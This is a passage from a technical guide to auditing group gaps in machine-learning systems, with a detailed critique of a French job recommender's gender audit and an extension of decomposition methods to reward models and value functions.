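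An auditor can present such a result as a range of conclusions instead of a single one. *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (2026) does this in a fairness audit by repeating the test at increasing strengths of unmeasured confounding. In one case, the lower confidence limit was still about 0.21 at the strongest setting, above the compliance threshold of 0.05. Readers can judge the range better if the report also gives the strength of a familiar control, as the Japanese study did.

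### When the parts have a causal meaning

Vafa, Blei and Athey state in *Decomposing Changes in the Gender Wage Gap over Worker Careers* that decompositions are descriptive and don't measure discrimination. Jackson and VanderWeele show that, under stronger assumptions, the explained part can have a causal meaning if the analyst specifies an intervention on a control, such as raising Black men's test scores to match white men's. This interpretation doesn't require imagining that race could be assigned.

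Their analysis of the wage gap between Black and white men compares four interventions:

| What the intervention equalises | Log wage gap before | Log wage gap after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Childhood circumstances | 0.41 | 0.30 | 26% |
| Test scores, among men with the same childhood circumstances | 0.30 | 0.11 | 65% |
| Both | 0.41 | 0.11 | 74% |
| Test scores only | 0.41 | 0.14 | 66% |

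The 65 and 66 percent figures depend on the condition that no unmeasured factor affects both test scores and wages among otherwise similar men. The 26 percent figure depends on the condition that no unmeasured factor affects both childhood circumstances and wages among men of the same race and age. The 74 percent figure depends on both conditions. The 66 percent figure is also imprecise, because the remaining gap of 0.14 has a standard error of 0.10.

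The 65 percent applies only to the gap between men from similar backgrounds, not to the whole gap. If poor Black children scored only as well as equally poor white children, the differences in test scores that come from poverty would remain.

Shen, Visoki and colleagues (2024) developed a sensitivity analysis for these causal estimates in *A Calibrated Sensitivity Analysis for Weighted Causal Decompositions*. When they applied it to a health disparity, the estimated benefit of the intervention was small, and unmeasured factors could easily have produced it.

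Suppose a firm says, in an audit of its past hiring, that certificates explain 10 points of the gap. The auditor can conclude that helping members of B earn certificates would close those 10 points only by assuming that no unrecorded trait, such as persistence, makes people more likely both to earn a certificate and to get hired. When auditing a model's score, the auditor can add the certificate to an applicant's file and run the model again. This gives the exact effect of that input on the score without assuming anything about persistence. It doesn't show how the applicant would do at the job, or what else in the file would have changed if the applicant had really earned the certificate.

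### Better controls and legitimate controls

Meeting all these conditions would not settle the dispute over which controls are legitimate. If the auditor found the recruiters' interview marks and controlled for them, the unexplained part in the first row of the example would fall from 8 points to 5. That would be the right correction if the marks measured how well people could do the job. But if recruiters had marked members of B down for their accents, the 3 points would be part of the unfair treatment, and controlling for the marks would hide them.

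CAREER could use work histories to detect that a manager used to be a secretary and that such managers earn less. It couldn't determine whether she had chosen secretarial work or had applied for an engineering job and lost it to a less able man. An auditor who considers a missing factor in a sensitivity analysis should therefore name it and ask whether it would justify the gap if it had been recorded.

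## A complete audit: a job recommender trained on past hires

In *Fairness in job recommendations*, an early application of wage-gap decomposition to a model trained on past decisions, Bied, Gaillac and colleagues (2023) audited a recommender that some of them had built with Pôle emploi, the French public employment service (now France Travail). The service was not using the recommender at the time. They asked whether it showed women and men different jobs, how much of the difference came from what people were looking for and qualified to do, and whether the rest was larger than in real hiring. The tables are detailed enough that readers can redo much of the reasoning and, in places, reach a different conclusion.

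### The recommender and its training data

The data cover 1.2 million job seekers and 2.2 million job advertisements in the Auvergne-Rhône-Alpes region from 2019 to mid-2022, with 285,992 hires as the historical labels. Bied and colleagues trained the model on hires from 85 percent of the weeks and kept the rest for testing.

The recommender works in two stages. The first quickly picks 1,000 advertisements for each job seeker. The second, a neural network, scores how likely each is to lead to a hire and ranks them by that score. For 35 percent of the people hired in the test weeks, the job they got was among their top 20 recommendations. Researchers call this share *recall at 20*.

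The recommender is group-blind, because gender is not one of its inputs. Changing only the gender on someone's record, as Zhang and Kuhn did on Chinese job boards, would therefore not affect its recommendations. But the recommender receives 483 numbers about each person, describing things like their past unemployment, number of children and CV text. Much of this information is related to gender. A separate model predicted people's gender correctly about 88 percent of the time using only facts such as education, occupation and desired wage.

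### Splitting the gap in recommended jobs

Bied and colleagues looked at the first advertisement on each person's list rather than decomposing the recommender's scores. They recorded its wage, distance from the person's home, hours and contract type. They also recorded whether women made up less than 20 percent of the people seeking work in that occupation, and what share of five search criteria the job met.

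Their controls are stated preferences and qualifications. The preferences include the lowest wage the person would accept and the occupation, contract, hours and commuting time they wanted. The qualifications include experience, skills, languages and driving licences.

The figures below are for everyone registered in one week of 2022. Each is the women's average minus the men's.

| First recommended job | Everyone | Common support | Common support, after controls |
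|---|---|---|---|
| Log wage | −0.023 | −0.016 | −0.004 |
| Distance from home (km) | −0.47 | −0.23 | +0.40 |
| Weekly hours | −2.9 | −2.0 | −0.4 |
| Permanent contract (percentage points) | −4.0 | −3.4 | −1.4 |
| Male-dominated occupation (percentage points) | −41.1 | −21.9 | −3.3 |
| Fit with search criteria (0 to 1) | −0.028 | −0.019 | −0.011 |

Overall, the jobs recommended to women paid about 2.3 percent less. Bied and colleagues report that 17 percent of this gap is unexplained, which is 0.004 divided by 0.023. But the 0.004 covers only people on common support, while the 0.023 covers everyone. On common support, the unexplained share is 0.004 divided by 0.016, or 25 percent. *Équité dans les recommandations d'emploi*, the slides for a September 2023 talk by Bied, Caillou and colleagues, gives the 25 percent figure.

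The 17 percent is misleading because it suggests that the controls explain the other 83 percent. Ñopo's formula, which keeps people without counterparts in the total, gives a different account:

−0.023 = −0.012 (explained) − 0.004 (unexplained) − 0.007 (outside the overlap)

The controls explain only about half of the full gap. Another 30 percent comes from people the audit could not match with similar people of the other gender.

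Restricting the analysis to common support dropped 124,537 of the 358,682 people (about 35 percent), including 37.5 percent of the men and 32 percent of the women. The model predicted these people's gender with more than 95 percent confidence, so many of them were probably looking for work in occupations with few members of the other gender. Dropping them almost halved the gap in male-dominated occupations. If occupational segregation is one of the inequities under audit, the comparison excludes much of the evidence for it.

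The distance gap changes sign after controls. On common support, women's recommended jobs were 0.23 km closer to home than men's, but among people with the same search criteria and qualifications, women's were 0.40 km farther away. The explained part is therefore −0.63 km and the unexplained part is +0.40 km. These partly cancel, so an auditor who saw only the small total would miss both.

### How firm is the 25 percent?

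Bied and colleagues estimated the unexplained part with a form of double machine learning that fits this equation:

Y − m(Z) = τ × (G − p(Z)) + error

Y is a feature of the recommended job, Z is the list of controls, and G is 1 for women and 0 for men. m(Z) is the average of Y among people with the same values of Z, and p(Z) is the share of women among them. τ is the unexplained gap.

The equation assumes that τ is the same for everybody. If τ varies, the method gives an average in which each person's weight is p × (1 − p), where p is the probability that someone with their controls is a woman. A person with p = 0.5 then counts about five times as much as a person with p = 0.05. Bied and colleagues interpret the result as the Oaxaca-Blinder unexplained part with men as the reference group, but this weighting can make the two differ. They don't give a version with women as the reference group.

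They did repeat the analysis with three methods of estimating m and p:

| Method | Unexplained log wage gap | Share of the gap on common support |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | −0.004 | 25% |
| Lasso | −0.006 | 38% |
| XGBoost | −0.010 | 63% |

The sign and statistical significance of the results, which they call robust, do not depend on this choice, but the unexplained share ranges from a quarter to nearly two-thirds. For male-dominated occupations, the unexplained gap ranges from 3.3 to 11.0 percentage points. An auditor could narrow these ranges by checking which method best predicts wages and gender for people outside its training data.

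*Toward Job Recommendation for All*, by Bied, Nathan and colleagues, describes the recommender in more detail and reports another audit in the same region. In that audit, the log wage gap was −0.007 before controls and −0.006 after, so the controls explained very little of it. The list of controls was similar, but the recommender had a higher recall and was probably a different version. The 25 percent is best read as one estimate among several.

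### Comparing recommendations with real hires

Bied and colleagues compared the recommender's gaps with the gaps in the labels to find out whether the recommender had inherited them. For 25,783 people hired in the test weeks, they compared the recommended job with the job the person got. For 12,515 of these people, they also compared it with the jobs the person had applied for. All the gaps below are measured on common support and after controls.

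| Women minus men | Hires | Recommendations to the same people | Applications | Recommendations to the same people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log wage | −0.010 | −0.005 | −0.012 | −0.011 |
| Distance (km) | −1.7 | +0.5 | −4.3 | +0.5 |
| Weekly hours | −1.1 | −0.7 | −1.2 | −0.7 |
| Male-dominated occupation (points) | −14.1 | −5.8 | −14.2 | −6.7 |
| Fit with search criteria | −0.019 | −0.022 | −0.029 | −0.025 |

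A recommender trained on hires could easily have had larger gaps than the hires themselves, because choosing the top advertisement turns small differences in likelihood into large differences in what people are shown. If people with one kind of CV are hired for care jobs slightly more often than for warehouse jobs, a recommender that always puts the likelier job first will show care jobs to all of them.

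This did not happen with wages. Women took jobs that paid 1.0 percent less than those comparable men took, and the jobs recommended to women paid 0.5 percent less than those recommended to comparable men. The estimated difference between the two gaps is 0.004 log points, with a p-value of 0.099, which implies a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.001 to 0.009. This interval allows for the recommender having widened the wage gap by at most about 0.1 percentage points. The comparison with applications is less precise and allows for a widening of about 0.5 percentage points.

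Bied and colleagues conclude that the system reflects existing differences but does not exacerbate them. Their figures support this for pay, hours and male-dominated occupations, but they overlook an exception for distance. They write that, apart from hours and male-dominated occupations, the gaps in recommendations did not differ significantly from those in applications, but their table shows a highly significant difference of 4.9 km for distance. Women took jobs 1.7 km closer to home than comparable men did, while the recommender suggested jobs 0.5 km farther from home to women than to comparable men. The companion audit found a similar difference between recommendations and hires. This makes the recommendations less useful for women who need or prefer to work near home.

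### What "does not exacerbate" leaves open

The comparison covers only the gaps that remain after controls. In the example of the 200 job applicants, the new system eliminated the unexplained gap and doubled the explained one. Something similar could happen here if a stated wish for part-time work affected the rankings more than it affects real hiring. Bied and colleagues would have needed to compare the raw gaps as well to detect this.

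The benchmark may also be unfair. A hire requires an application and an acceptance, so the labels mix the choices of job seekers with those of recruiters. Bied and colleagues use applications to separate the two, reasoning that applications mainly reflect what job seekers want. A large difference between the recommendations and the applications would suggest that the recommender had also learned recruiters' biases.

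Their own model of job search shows a weakness in this test. A person applies if

gain from the job ≥ cost of applying ÷ expected chance of being hired

Suppose applying takes 1 unit of effort and getting the job would be worth 5 units more than staying unemployed. Someone who expects a 50 percent chance of success will apply, because the job only has to be worth 2 units more to justify the effort. Someone who expects a 10 percent chance won't, because it would have to be worth 10 units more. If women expect rejection in well-paid occupations, perhaps from experience, they will apply less often even if they want those jobs just as much. Discrimination could then produce the same gap in applications and recommendations. Bied and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that this kind of self-censorship can affect the training data.

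The comparison also leaves out people nobody hired. A woman who applied for twenty jobs and got none has no hire to compare with her recommendation.

The French result also does not carry over to other recommenders. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) compared an algorithm with human recruiters at the job site Jobindex. Women were underrepresented among the candidates that recruiters found, and the algorithm's recommendations were even less fair.

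### Stated preferences as controls

The lowest wage a person will accept is the most doubtful control on the list. At Japan's employment offices, women asked for much lower pay than men. Suppose a man and a woman in France are equally qualified nurses, but he earned €17 an hour and she earned €15 because their last employer underpaid women. Each now asks for at least their old wage. If the recommender shows him jobs at €17 and her jobs at €15, an audit that controls for the lowest wage each will accept will count the whole €2 gap as explained.

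Bied and colleagues have a good reason to control for preferences in general, because an employment service that ignored what people asked for would send them many useless recommendations. They also recognise that a policymaker might object to passing on preferences that come from social norms or other constraints. But the desired wage differs from the other preferences because it is a minimum. A person who asks for 20 hours a week may not want 35, whereas someone who will accept €15 would usually be glad to get €17.

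Since the controls already fall into two groups, the auditors could have reported the gap controlling only for qualifications, then added occupation, hours and commuting time, and finally the desired wage. Readers who reject the desired wage as a control could then have used the earlier figures.

Because the recommender is group-blind, any true unexplained gap must come from the inputs left out of the controls, which include number of children, unemployment history and CV text. (An imperfect regression can add a false gap.) Adding these inputs as controls one at a time would show which of them matter. If much of the gap disappeared after controlling for number of children, for example, the employment service could consider removing that input.

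### The adversarial correction

Bied and colleagues then tried to reduce the gaps with *adversarial training*. A second neural network, the adversary, tries to guess each person's gender from the recommender's internal representation of the person and the job. The recommender learns to predict hires while making the adversary fail:

recommender's loss = error in predicting hires − λ × adversary's error

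A larger λ puts more weight on hiding gender. The table shows results for three of the five settings they tried, measured on people hired in the test weeks.

| | λ = 0 | λ = 0.01 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall at 20 | 0.351 | 0.346 | 0.335 |
| Recall at 20, women | 0.366 | 0.361 | 0.348 |
| Recall at 20, men | 0.333 | 0.329 | 0.320 |
| Adversary's accuracy | – | 78% | 53% |
| Log wage gap before controls | −0.012 | −0.001 | −0.001 |
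| Log wage gap after controls | −0.005 | −0.001 | −0.001 |
| Gap in weekly hours after controls | −0.70 | −0.10 | −0.13 |

At the strongest setting, the adversary did no better than guessing "woman" every time, which would have been right for the 53 percent of hires who were women. The gaps shrank but did not all disappear. Recall fell by 1.8 percentage points for women and 1.3 for men, though it was still higher for women. Among the 41,787 people hired in the test weeks, about 400 more women and 250 more men got a job that was not in their top 20 recommendations.

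The trade-off looks much milder at λ = 0.01, where recall falls by only half a percentage point and the gaps are already about as small as they get. Raising λ to 1 lowers recall by another 1.1 points and barely reduces the gaps further.

Recall is also an imperfect measure of how much the correction worsens recommendations, because it measures agreement with past hires. If some of those hires put women in worse jobs than they could have had, a fairer recommender should disagree with them, and its recall will fall. But people may also ignore recommendations far from what they had in mind, as Bied and colleagues point out, and the correction would then make the service worse without reducing any inequality. Only a trial with job seekers can distinguish these cases.

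The correction is also blunt because it hides everything related to gender, including preferences people really hold. Bied and colleagues left for future work a version that targets only the gap remaining after controls.

### Other work by the team

The team had already begun testing its recommenders on job seekers before the audit appeared, though without the fairness correction. *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get* (Bied, Caillou and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, from March 2022 and June 2023, with 49,920 participants in all. It argues that predicting hires is the wrong objective for a recommender, because a job's value to a person depends on both their chance of getting it and how much they would gain from it. In the second experiment, two recommenders that used predictions of what people would apply for got about twice as many applications as one based on stated search criteria.

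They leave fairness to future research. They also list sex among the inputs of their machine-learning recommender, whereas the 2023 audit excluded sex. If the versions in these experiments use sex, the audit's results may not apply to them, and an auditor should start by changing the recorded sex and checking whether the recommendations change.

A much larger trial began in February 2025. *Testing Recommender System with jobseekers in France* (Nathan, 2025) describes a plan to cover about 500,000 job seekers in 3,060 small labour markets and send some of them weekly recommendations. The outcomes include employment and earnings, and the team plans to compare effects by gender. This could show whether women and men benefit equally, which a comparison with past hires cannot. The registered end date is 31 December 2026.

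J-PAL's *Recommender System in the Labor-Market* describes another planned trial, which will recommend candidates to employers and examine whether the system ranks women too low. The website of Vadore, the project behind all this work, still lists the 2023 audit as its main output on fairness and mentions plans for randomized tests of fairness adjustments.

### A checklist for judging such an audit

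- Whose decisions do the labels record, and who is missing from them?
- Do the total gap and its two parts cover the same people? How many people did the auditors drop, and how much of the gap went with them?
- How large is the gap with qualifications as the only controls, before the auditors add stated preferences?
- How much does the unexplained share change with a different estimator or reference group?
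- Did the auditors compare the model's gaps with those in the labels both before and after controls, and did they give a confidence interval for the difference?
- Does the written conclusion hold for every outcome in the tables, including any whose sign changed?
- If the auditors tested a correction, what did each group lose at each strength, and does the measure of loss assume that past decisions were right?
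- Is the audited version the one now in use, with the same inputs?

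## Applying the method to reward and value functions

The audit of the French job recommender compared wages, distances and weekly hours, which have the same units for women and men. Rewards have no natural unit, and a reward of zero has no fixed meaning. If a reward model scores answers to one group's questions 3 points higher, the raters may have favoured that group, or the difference may be an arbitrary result of training that affects nothing. A decomposition will split the gap into two parts either way, so an auditor first has to know how much of the gap the training data determined.

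### The constant in a reward model

Developers usually train a reward model on pairs of answers to the same prompt. The standard formula is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons in general:

P(raters prefer answer 1 to answer 2) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Here r₁ and r₂ are the rewards of the two answers. Equal rewards give a probability of 50 percent, and a 1-point lead gives 73 percent. Training adjusts the rewards until these probabilities match the raters' choices as closely as possible. The formula uses only the difference between the rewards, so adding the same number to every reward for one prompt doesn't change the predictions.

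Suppose one prompt comes from a member of group A and another from a member of group B:

| | Reward of answer 1 | Reward of answer 2 | Chance that raters prefer answer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's prompt | 5 | 4 | 73% |
| B's prompt | 2 | 1 | 73% |
| B's prompt after adding 3 | 5 | 4 | 73% |

Adding 3 to B's rewards removes the whole gap between the groups, and the raters' choices fit the original and shifted rewards equally well. An auditor who decomposed the original gap would therefore be splitting a number that the data do not determine. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, also warn that rewards for different prompts may not share a common scale.

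The constant doesn't affect a chatbot that developers tune on the rewards, either. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the formula for the ideal result of such tuning:

new probability of an answer = old probability × e^(β × reward) ÷ Z

The number β controls how strongly the rewards affect the probabilities, and Z makes the probabilities for each prompt add up to one. Adding 3 to every reward multiplies both each answer's term and Z by e^(3β), so the probabilities stay the same. GRPO, a common tuning method, removes any such constant by subtracting the average reward of a batch of answers to the same prompt.

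A trained network gives each prompt some constant, and these constants may differ consistently between groups. Any such difference is a property of the network that the raters' choices did not require, so it is poor evidence that the model inherited the raters' prejudices.

The constant matters if somebody compares rewards across prompts. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains that a single Bradley-Terry score is not the probability that an answer is correct, and that the guide's examples of routing and safety checks need a further calibration step. Suppose a company sends every answer with a reward below 3 to a human reviewer. Both answers to A's prompt go out immediately, while both answers to B's prompt wait for review. The cut-off turns an arbitrary constant into a delay for B, and the auditor should decompose that delay.

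A similar problem can arise within one prompt. Suppose the prompt is a job advertisement, the "answers" are applicants' files, and recruiters compare applicants only within group A or within group B. Their choices are then consistent with any gap in scores between the groups. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, proves that if Bradley-Terry scores fit the choices exactly and a chain of comparisons connects all the candidates, the scores are unique except for one shared constant. An auditor should therefore count the comparisons between groups before interpreting a gap.

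Mentioning a group in a prompt can change a reward model's scores by different amounts for different answers. To detect this, Demir and colleagues score the same answer under two prompts that differ only in the group they mention. Suppose answers written for group A's prompt score 0.5 higher under that prompt than under group B's, while answers written for B's prompt score only 0.1 higher under A's. The average, 0.3, is a constant bonus for A's prompt. Half the difference, 0.2, is a bonus each answer gets under the prompt it was written for. GRPO cancels the 0.3, but the 0.2 rewards the chatbot for answering the two groups differently. Demir and colleagues found both kinds of bonus in a real reward model.

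### Noisy raters can look like unequal treatment

Comparing only answers to the same prompt removes the constants, but the size of a reward difference still depends on how consistently the raters chose. If raters choose less consistently on group B's prompts, perhaps because they know less about the subjects B asks about, the reward differences will be smaller for B, even if the better answer is better by the same amount in both groups and raters want the same things in both.

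| | True difference in quality | Raters' noise | Learned reward difference | Raters choose the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's prompts | 2 | 1 | 2 | 88% |
| B's prompts | 2 | 2 | 1 | 73% |

An auditor who controlled for quality would find that each point of quality earns 1 point of reward on A's prompts and 0.5 on B's. The auditor might then report that the raters cared less about giving B good answers, mistaking inconsistent ratings for a lack of care. The inconsistency may still harm B, since it gives the chatbot a weaker signal to learn from, but the remedy would be better-informed raters.

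*Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares using one reward scale for very different prompts to using one rating system for chess, Go and poker. The paper suggests that developers could let the model learn how much the noise varies. That would help only if something in the data separated noise from reward.

Sociologists have the same problem with logistic regression, which uses the same formula to predict yes-or-no outcomes. Allison (1999), in *Comparing Logit and Probit Coefficients Across Groups*, explains that the regression can't estimate a characteristic's underlying effect, only this ratio:

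coefficient = underlying effect ÷ spread of the unrecorded factors

If the spread differs between two groups, their coefficients will differ even when the underlying effects are the same. Allison's example uses 301 male and 177 female biochemists who were assistant professors. Each additional article was associated with a 7.6 percent increase in a man's odds of promotion in a given year, but only a 3.5 percent increase in a woman's. The difference was statistically significant and seems to show that departments gave women less credit for their work.

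But women's careers probably varied more in unrecorded ways. Allison fitted a model in which every characteristic had the same underlying effect for both sexes and only the spread of these unrecorded differences could vary. The estimated spread was 26 percent smaller for men, and the data did not clearly reject this model (p = 0.13). When he also allowed the effect of articles to differ by sex, that difference was no longer significant. The original comparison therefore couldn't distinguish less credit for women's articles from more variation in everything else, though this doesn't prove that departments treated women equally.

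To separate them, the analyst must assume that at least one characteristic has the same underlying effect in both groups. An auditor of a reward model could try something similar by adding the same factual error to answers in both groups. If the error lowers the reward by 2 points on A's prompts and 1 point on B's, and raters dislike errors equally in both, the auditor needs to double B's reward differences before comparing them with A's. The assumption could fail if raters are better at spotting errors on A's subjects.

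### Spread and cut-offs in hiring experiments

Unequal spread can also mislead an auditor who looks only at yes-or-no decisions, an objection the economists James Heckman and Peter Siegelman raised to paired hiring experiments in 1993. Suppose employers call back anyone whose ability they estimate at 7 points or more, and the invented résumés score 5 points in both groups. Employers add a guess about what the résumé leaves out, and these guesses average zero in both groups but have a standard deviation of 2 points for group A and 1 for group B. About 16 percent of A's applicants then reach the cut-off, compared with 2 percent of B's.

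If the researchers had sent stronger résumés, worth 9 points, 84 percent of A's applicants and 98 percent of B's would have got a callback. The employers use the same cut-off in both versions and deduct no points for group membership, but the experiment seems to show discrimination against B with the weaker résumés and against A with the stronger ones.

David Neumark, whose pooled regression is one way to choose a reference rule, developed a correction that uses résumés of varying quality. In *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies* (2012), he assumes that qualifications improve an employer's opinion of Black and white applicants equally. If better qualifications then raise callbacks more for white applicants, the unrecorded factors must vary more among Black applicants.

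In Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment, better résumés raised the callback rate from 8.5 to 10.8 percent for white-sounding names, but only from 6.2 to 6.7 percent for Black-sounding ones. In one version of a model fitted to these data, a Black-sounding name reduced the chance of a callback by 2.4 percentage points. Employers' lower opinion of these applicants accounted for −8.6 points, and the wider spread in their unobserved qualities for +6.2. By this estimate the raw gap understates discrimination, although neither the +6.2 nor the difference in spread was statistically significant.

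The correction can also weaken evidence of discrimination. Neumark and Rich applied it to other field experiments and found that the evidence remained for housing, but in about half of the labour-market cases the estimated discrimination fell to near zero or lost statistical significance.

Neumark regards the effect of spread as largely an artifact of sending employers résumés from a narrow range of quality. That explanation doesn't apply to a screening model trained on real hiring decisions. If a difference in spread leads the firm to reject more members of B, those rejections are real, and the auditor should include them in the gap. But the unexplained part of the gap then doesn't show that recruiters thought less of B.

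### When recruiters skim some files

Raters may also pay more attention to some comparisons than to others. Xing distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the answers are about equally good from those that are hard because the difference takes effort to see. Raters split nearly 50–50 in both cases, so a Bradley-Terry model learns a small reward difference from both.

One of Xing's numerical examples is easy to restate as a hiring problem. Ada is the best of three applicants, Ben is second and Carl is last. Recruiters skim Ada's file but read the other two carefully.

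| Comparison | Recruiters prefer the better applicant | Log odds |
|---|---|---|
| Ada and Ben | 60% | 0.4 |
| Ada and Carl | 60% | 0.4 |
| Ben and Carl | 88% | 2.0 |

In each of the three comparisons, most recruiters choose the better applicant, but a Bradley-Terry model trained on all three with equal weight ranks Ben above Ada. Its scores must fit all the comparisons together, and Ben's large lead over Carl outweighs Ada's small lead over Ben. If recruiters usually skim the files of group B, able members of B could receive lower rewards in the same way, even though no recruiter prefers a worse applicant from A.

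An auditor can check whether one set of scores fits the choices exactly by adding the log odds around a circle. If it does, the sum is zero. Here, going from Ada to Ben to Carl and back to Ada gives 0.4 + 2.0 − 0.4 = 2.0. Xing found circular patterns beyond what chance would produce in Chatbot Arena, where people choose between chatbots' answers.

Passing the check is not evidence of fairness. If every recruiter subtracts a fixed amount from the score of each member of B, the log odds still add up to zero, and the learned reward includes the penalty.

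More votes of the same kind don't solve the problem either. Xing proves that comparison probabilities alone can't separate the value of an answer from the raters' attention and habits, such as choosing whichever answer comes first. Even when the data contain some information, halving the raters' attention roughly quadruples the number of votes needed. Recording how long raters spend on each file may help, because response times contain information that the votes don't.

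### Potential-based shaping

A value function adds up rewards over time, which gives another way to change a gap without changing behaviour. Suppose an employment service uses a program to plan support for people in work, and the program gets a reward of 1 for each month a person keeps their job, with no discount for later months. Members of A have a 90 percent chance of keeping the job from one month to the next, and members of B have 80 percent. The value of a new job is therefore 1 ÷ 0.1 = 10 for A and 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5 for B.

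*Potential-based shaping* gives each state a number Φ, its potential, and changes the reward for moving from state s to state s′ by action a:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, which is 1 if later rewards count in full. The potential that is added on entering a state is subtracted on leaving it, so everything cancels except the potential of the starting state. The value of every plan from state s falls by Φ(s), and the best plan remains the best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved this in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. They also showed that any other kind of change, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, can alter the best plan in some environment.

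Now suppose the state of being a member of A with a job has a potential of 5, and every other state has a potential of zero. A's reward stays at 1 while the job continues but falls to −4 in the month it ends. A's value drops from 10 to 5, which equals B's value. The gap disappears, but the program still chooses the same support for every person, and members of A still keep their jobs twice as long as members of B.

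Shaping is harmless only when the program compares plans for the same person. If the service has one place on a course and gives it to the person with the highest value, the change in A's potential could decide who gets it. In that case, as with the reward cut-off, the auditor should look at who got the place.

### What different training data leave open

A reward function is *partially identifiable* if several versions of it would fit even unlimited data equally well. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out which changes to a reward function leave each kind of data unchanged. The last column applies their results to show whether a gap in starting values between two groups has a definite size.

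| Training data | Changes to the reward that the data can't detect | Gap in starting values |
|---|---|---|
| The best actions in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions best | Open |
| Actions chosen with a known amount of noise | Shaping, and moving reward between possible next states without changing the average | Open |
| Comparisons of whole histories, with known noise | Shaping with the same potential at every start | Fixed |
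| Choices between gambles over whole histories | The same shaping, and multiplying all rewards by a positive number | Sign fixed, size open |

The comparisons determine the gap only because raters compare histories from different starting points, including those of different groups. Raters of chatbot answers normally compare answers to the same prompt, so each prompt can have its own potential, which is again a constant that the comparisons don't determine.

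Skalse and colleagues argue that ambiguity is harmless when every reward function that fits the data gives the same result in the intended use. This test suggests that an auditor should not decompose a value gap if two reward functions fit the data equally well but give different gaps. Many kinds of data are good enough for finding the best plan in a fixed environment, but an audit of value gaps requires more information.

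### Tastes, beliefs and errors

*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward function from people's behaviour. A firm could apply it to old hiring decisions to work out what its recruiters were trying to achieve. The result depends on what the firm assumes about how well recruiters pursue their goals.

Suppose recruiters hire members of A who score at least 6 on a test and members of B who score at least 8. Three different accounts fit these decisions perfectly:

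| Account | What recruiters want | Why B needs 2 more points |
|---|---|---|
| Taste | Able people, but preferably from A | They count membership of B as a cost of 2 points |
| Belief | Able people | They think B's test results overstate ability by 2 points |
| Error | Able people | They skim B's files and miss strengths worth 2 points |

A program that assumes recruiters are rational and well informed will learn a reward function with a 2-point penalty for B. If it assumes that recruiters care only about ability, it will learn no penalty and will attribute the difference in treatment to their beliefs or mistakes. An auditor who decomposed both reward functions would find an unexplained part of 2 points in the first and none in the second. The hiring decisions are the same in both cases, as is the harm to members of B who scored 6 or 7.

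Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a much more general version. They describe a person as a reward function and a *planner*, which turns the reward function into behaviour. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. The recruiters might have no goals and act from habit, find whatever they did rewarding, or always choose the worst action by their own standards.

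Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring simpler accounts doesn't rule out those absurd ones, because they are among the simplest. Any sensible account also has a counterpart of about the same complexity with the opposite reward function. Watching the recruiters in more situations may not solve the problem either. The analyst has to add what they call *normative assumptions*, judgements about what people want or how they go wrong that can't be inferred from behaviour alone.

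Such assumptions can be reasonable. If a firm shows recruiters that members of B do just as well in the job as members of A with the same test results, and the recruiters then stop requiring 2 extra points from members of B, their earlier beliefs seem to be the best explanation for the requirement. This conclusion assumes that the information changed what the recruiters believed and not what they wanted, which most people would accept. If the recruiters keep the requirement, the auditor still has to decide whether taste or carelessness explains it.

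Many audits don't need to distinguish between taste and belief as reasons for a higher standard. Neumark notes that American employers may not rely on assumptions about the average abilities of different races or sexes, so either reason can be illegal. The distinction matters more when choosing a remedy, because better information might correct a belief but would do little to change a taste.

### Splitting a value gap into rewards and transitions

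A non-exhaustive search found no published applications of the Kitagawa-Oaxaca-Blinder method to reward or value functions. The split below is an original derivation from the definition of a value function, and nobody has tested it in an audit.

Let r be the list of average rewards in each state. Let M be a table showing, for each starting state, how often a person can expect to be in every state from then on, with later visits counting for less if the program discounts the future. Then V = Mr, where V is the list of values. In matrix terms, M = (I − γP)⁻¹, where P contains the chances of moving between states and I is the identity matrix. For groups A and B:

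V_A − V_B = M_A (r_A − r_B) + (M_A − M_B) r_B

The first term, the reward part, comes from different rewards in the same states. The second, the transition part, comes from spending different amounts of time in those states. Adding and subtracting M_A r_B gives the formula, just as the pay decomposition adds and subtracts what B would earn under A's rule.

In the employment example, "in work" is the only state with a reward, so M is 10 for A and 5 for B, and r is 1 for both. The reward part is 10 × (1 − 1) = 0 and the transition part is (10 − 5) × 1 = 5. An auditor who checked only the reward function would find the same rule for both groups and miss the whole gap.

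If the program also gives less reward for B's jobs, say 0.8 a month because they pay less, B's value falls to 4 and the gap grows to 6. The choice of reference then matters, as it does in a pay study:

| How the auditor splits the gap | Reward part | Transition part |
|---|---|---|
| A's time in work, B's rewards | 10 × 0.2 = 2 | 5 × 0.8 = 4 |
| B's time in work, A's rewards | 5 × 0.2 = 1 | 5 × 1.0 = 5 |

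The reward part can be split further if the reward is a weighted sum of components. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) shows that the value function is then the same weighted sum of the components' values. If the monthly difference of 0.2 consists of 0.3 for pay and −0.1 for commuting, the reward part of 2 consists of 3 for pay and −1 for commuting. That paper uses "decomposition" to mean splitting one agent's value by component, without comparing groups.

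Neither part corresponds to the explained or unexplained part of a pay gap. Members of group B may lose their jobs sooner because employers treat them unfairly, and a difference in rewards may be justified.

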